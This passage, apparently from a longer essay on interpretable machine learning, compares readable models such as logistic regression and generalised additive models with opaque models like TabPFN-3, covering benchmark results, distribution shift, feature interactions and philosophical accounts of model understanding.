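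Opaque models have improved since Rudin wrote. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) chose 51 real datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates and found that pretrained models did best on the smaller ones. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), its latest pretrained model beats every other model on that benchmark in a single pass, even those tuned for hours. A slower version leads every model outside its family by more than 200 Elo points, so it should beat any one of them on roughly three datasets out of four.

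Elo ratings, which come from chess, measure how often a competitor wins but not by how much. A lead of 0.0035 counts as much as a lead of 0.1, so a lender can't use the ratings to work out how much accuracy it would lose by keeping its logistic regression. But they do show that a lender who wants the most accurate predictions from tabular data should now expect to get them from an opaque model.

The last step of TabPFN-3 is relatively easy to follow because it estimates a new applicant's risk as a weighted vote among the past borrowers in the table. An analyst could in principle list the borrowers with the most weight, but the weights come from a network with 53 million parameters.

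Some readable models also perform better than others. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. When the outcome was a number, additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were clearly ahead. When the outcome was yes or no, no method was consistently best. Logistic regression is therefore a reasonable first choice among readable models for predicting default, while a straight-line model of house prices may well do worse than another readable model. The comparison didn't include opaque models.

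All these figures come from new cases that resemble the training data. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, consider what happens when conditions change. Suppose a lender predicts how much money it will lose on each loan, and that in its home region, losses on middle-income borrowers are $100 above the straight line that fits everyone best. A flexible model learns this bump and a linear model leaves it out. In a new region, the bump has the same shape but is only $40 high. The flexible model still adds $100, so it is off by $60, while the linear model is off by only $40. If the new bump were $60 high, the flexible model would win. They prove that the break-even point is one half:

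$$\frac{\langle g_s, g_t\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2} < \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $g_s$ is the nonlinear part of the pattern where the lender trained the model, $g_t$ is the nonlinear part where the lender uses it, and the ratio measures how much of the first remains in the second. When the ratio is below one half, the linear model has the smaller squared error. The proof assumes that the linear part of the pattern and the mix of borrowers stay the same. If the flexible model also has larger errors from learning on limited data, the ratio must be higher for it to match the linear model.

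This explains how a linear model can win, but not how often it does. In the heart study, the researchers applied their 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023. The AUC fell by 0.0011 for logistic regression and by 0.0009 for TabICL, so the extra patterns the flexible model had learned still held. This was an easy test, because the data came from the same survey in the same country a year later. Lin and colleagues also stress that a linear model has no protection against a misleading pattern that is linear.

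The gap in accuracy tends to be small when the effects are roughly additive and each column already summarises something relevant about the person, as most columns in credit and health records do. Lin and colleagues cite a 2019 review of clinical prediction studies in which machine learning did not consistently beat logistic regression. The gap is large for photos and sound, where a single pixel or sound sample means little. For data between these extremes, an analyst has to try both kinds of model. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one would have been.

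### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model lies between a logistic regression and an opaque model. It replaces each coefficient with a curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Logistic regression is the special case of an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. In the loan formula, each missed payment adds 0.7 to the log-odds. An additive model could add 0.9 for the first missed payment, 0.5 for the second and almost nothing after the fifth. One way to fit the curves is to adjust each in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeat until they stop changing. Because the model adds the contributions together, a reader can plot each curve separately and see that feature's full effect on the log-odds.

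People can also edit the curves. In the heart study, a single threshold for further tests caught 89% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75% of the women. Removing every term that involved sex from the additive model still left an average gap of 4.3 percentage points, because other features carry information about sex. Editing those terms and also shifting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 points. But the researchers also reduced the gap to 1.1 points in a set of boosted trees just by giving men and women different thresholds, which didn't require reading the trees. This weakens the support that the edits give to Rudin's third argument.

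An additive model can't represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals. Rentals peak in the morning and evening rush hours on working days, and around midday on days off. A purely additive model has to average the two patterns into one curve for the hour of day.

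The usual solution is to add terms for selected pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Adding terms for pairs of features improves accuracy, but a prediction no longer divides into one contribution per feature, because each pair term belongs to two features. No single plot shows a feature's full effect. In the bicycle model, a reader has to combine one curve with seven coloured surfaces to see the effect of the hour.

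The paper proposes giving a feature several curves and stating when each applies, such as one curve for the hour on working days and another on days off. On the bicycle data, this closed 83% of the accuracy gap between the plain additive model and the model with pair terms. Across 24 datasets it never did worse than the plain model, and 25 participants answered questions more accurately from its plots than from the coloured surfaces. One drawback is that the curve for temperature changes between day and night, so moving the hour past that boundary also changes the contribution of temperature. The authors have to mark these hidden jumps on the plot for the hour.

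### Are interactions what make a model unreadable?

*Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, an online essay, argues that interaction between features is the main reason a model is hard to read. A hundred small trees with three questions each are unreadable. If each tree has only one question, the reader can add up the trees for each feature and draw one graph per feature, however many trees there are.

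The essay also argues that some interactions exist only because the analyst chose the wrong scale. It gives invented prices for gemstones:

| | Small | Big |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $300 |
| Blue | $200 | $600 |

A model that adds effects starts at $100, adds $100 for blue and $200 for big, and predicts $400 for a big blue stone. It needs an interaction term of another $200 to reach the right price. A model that multiplies needs no such term, because blue doubles the price and big triples it:

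$$\text{price} = 100 \times 2^{\text{blue}} \times 3^{\text{big}}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, so an additive model of the logarithm of the price fits the table exactly. Logistic regression likewise models the logarithm of the odds as a sum. On that scale, the model needs no interaction term for the drug in the earlier example, although the drug raised the recovery rate by more percentage points in one group of patients than in the other.

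Changing the scale simplifies the formula, but the dollar prices stay the same. Being big still adds $200 to a red stone and $400 to a blue one, and a buyer who thinks in dollars has to work that out. A change of scale also can't remove an interaction that reverses direction. If big red stones cost more than small ones and big blue stones cost less, no change of scale would give size the same effect on both colours. The bicycle rentals have this kind of interaction, since they fall between the morning rush and midday on working days but rise on days off.

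But interactions can't fully explain why some models are hard to understand. People can follow a small decision tree, which consists almost entirely of interactions, while nobody can grasp the whole of a linear model with a million features and no interactions.

### Two philosophical views

Räz concludes from such cases that there is no single scale from readable to unreadable. He lists four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, larger size, more complicated curves and more complicated interactions. A model can do well on one and badly on another. His two paradigms, linear models and trees, stay separate even in MARS, a method that combines features of both. MARS measures simplicity as the sum of two penalties, one for each kind of complexity, and no theory determines how much weight each should get.

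An example from Lipton tests this view. A model's coefficient for flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features identify the very old, the very young and people with weak immune systems. Suppose a doctor has a logistic regression that lacks those features and links vaccination to a higher risk of flu. The doctor could read the coefficient correctly and predict every output of the model, yet wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu. A tree with vaccination as its first test would invite the same mistake, even though people grasp trees in a different way. The example shows that someone can fully have the kind of understanding Räz describes and be badly wrong about medicine, though it doesn't refute him, because he deliberately sets aside whether a model matches the world.

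The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in a 2022 article that whether a model helps us understand something depends mainly on the evidence linking the model to it, and much less on how simple the model is. According to Räz, she thinks people already understand machine-learning models well enough to learn from them about the systems they describe. Räz and Claus Beisbart have disputed this.

The heart study fits Sullivan's view well. Two of the 39 features were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan. Doctors often make such diagnoses and order such scans because of a heart attack, so both features can be consequences of one. Someone could read the logistic regression perfectly and still believe that it identifies people whose heart attack nobody has noticed yet. To avoid that mistake, they would need evidence about whether the heart attack or the scan came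 first, which a simple model doesn't provide. Removing the two features lowered the AUC of all ten models by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

The asthma rule is a harder case for Sullivan's argument. The researchers again lacked evidence about the world, but they looked for it only because they had read a strange rule. People need to know which link between a model and the world to investigate before they can collect evidence for it. A readable model lists all the candidates. A check on an opaque model can suggest some of them, and in the heart study such a check would probably have been enough. The boosted trees lost as much accuracy without the two features as the logistic regression did, so shuffling the two columns together should have shown that the trees relied on them.
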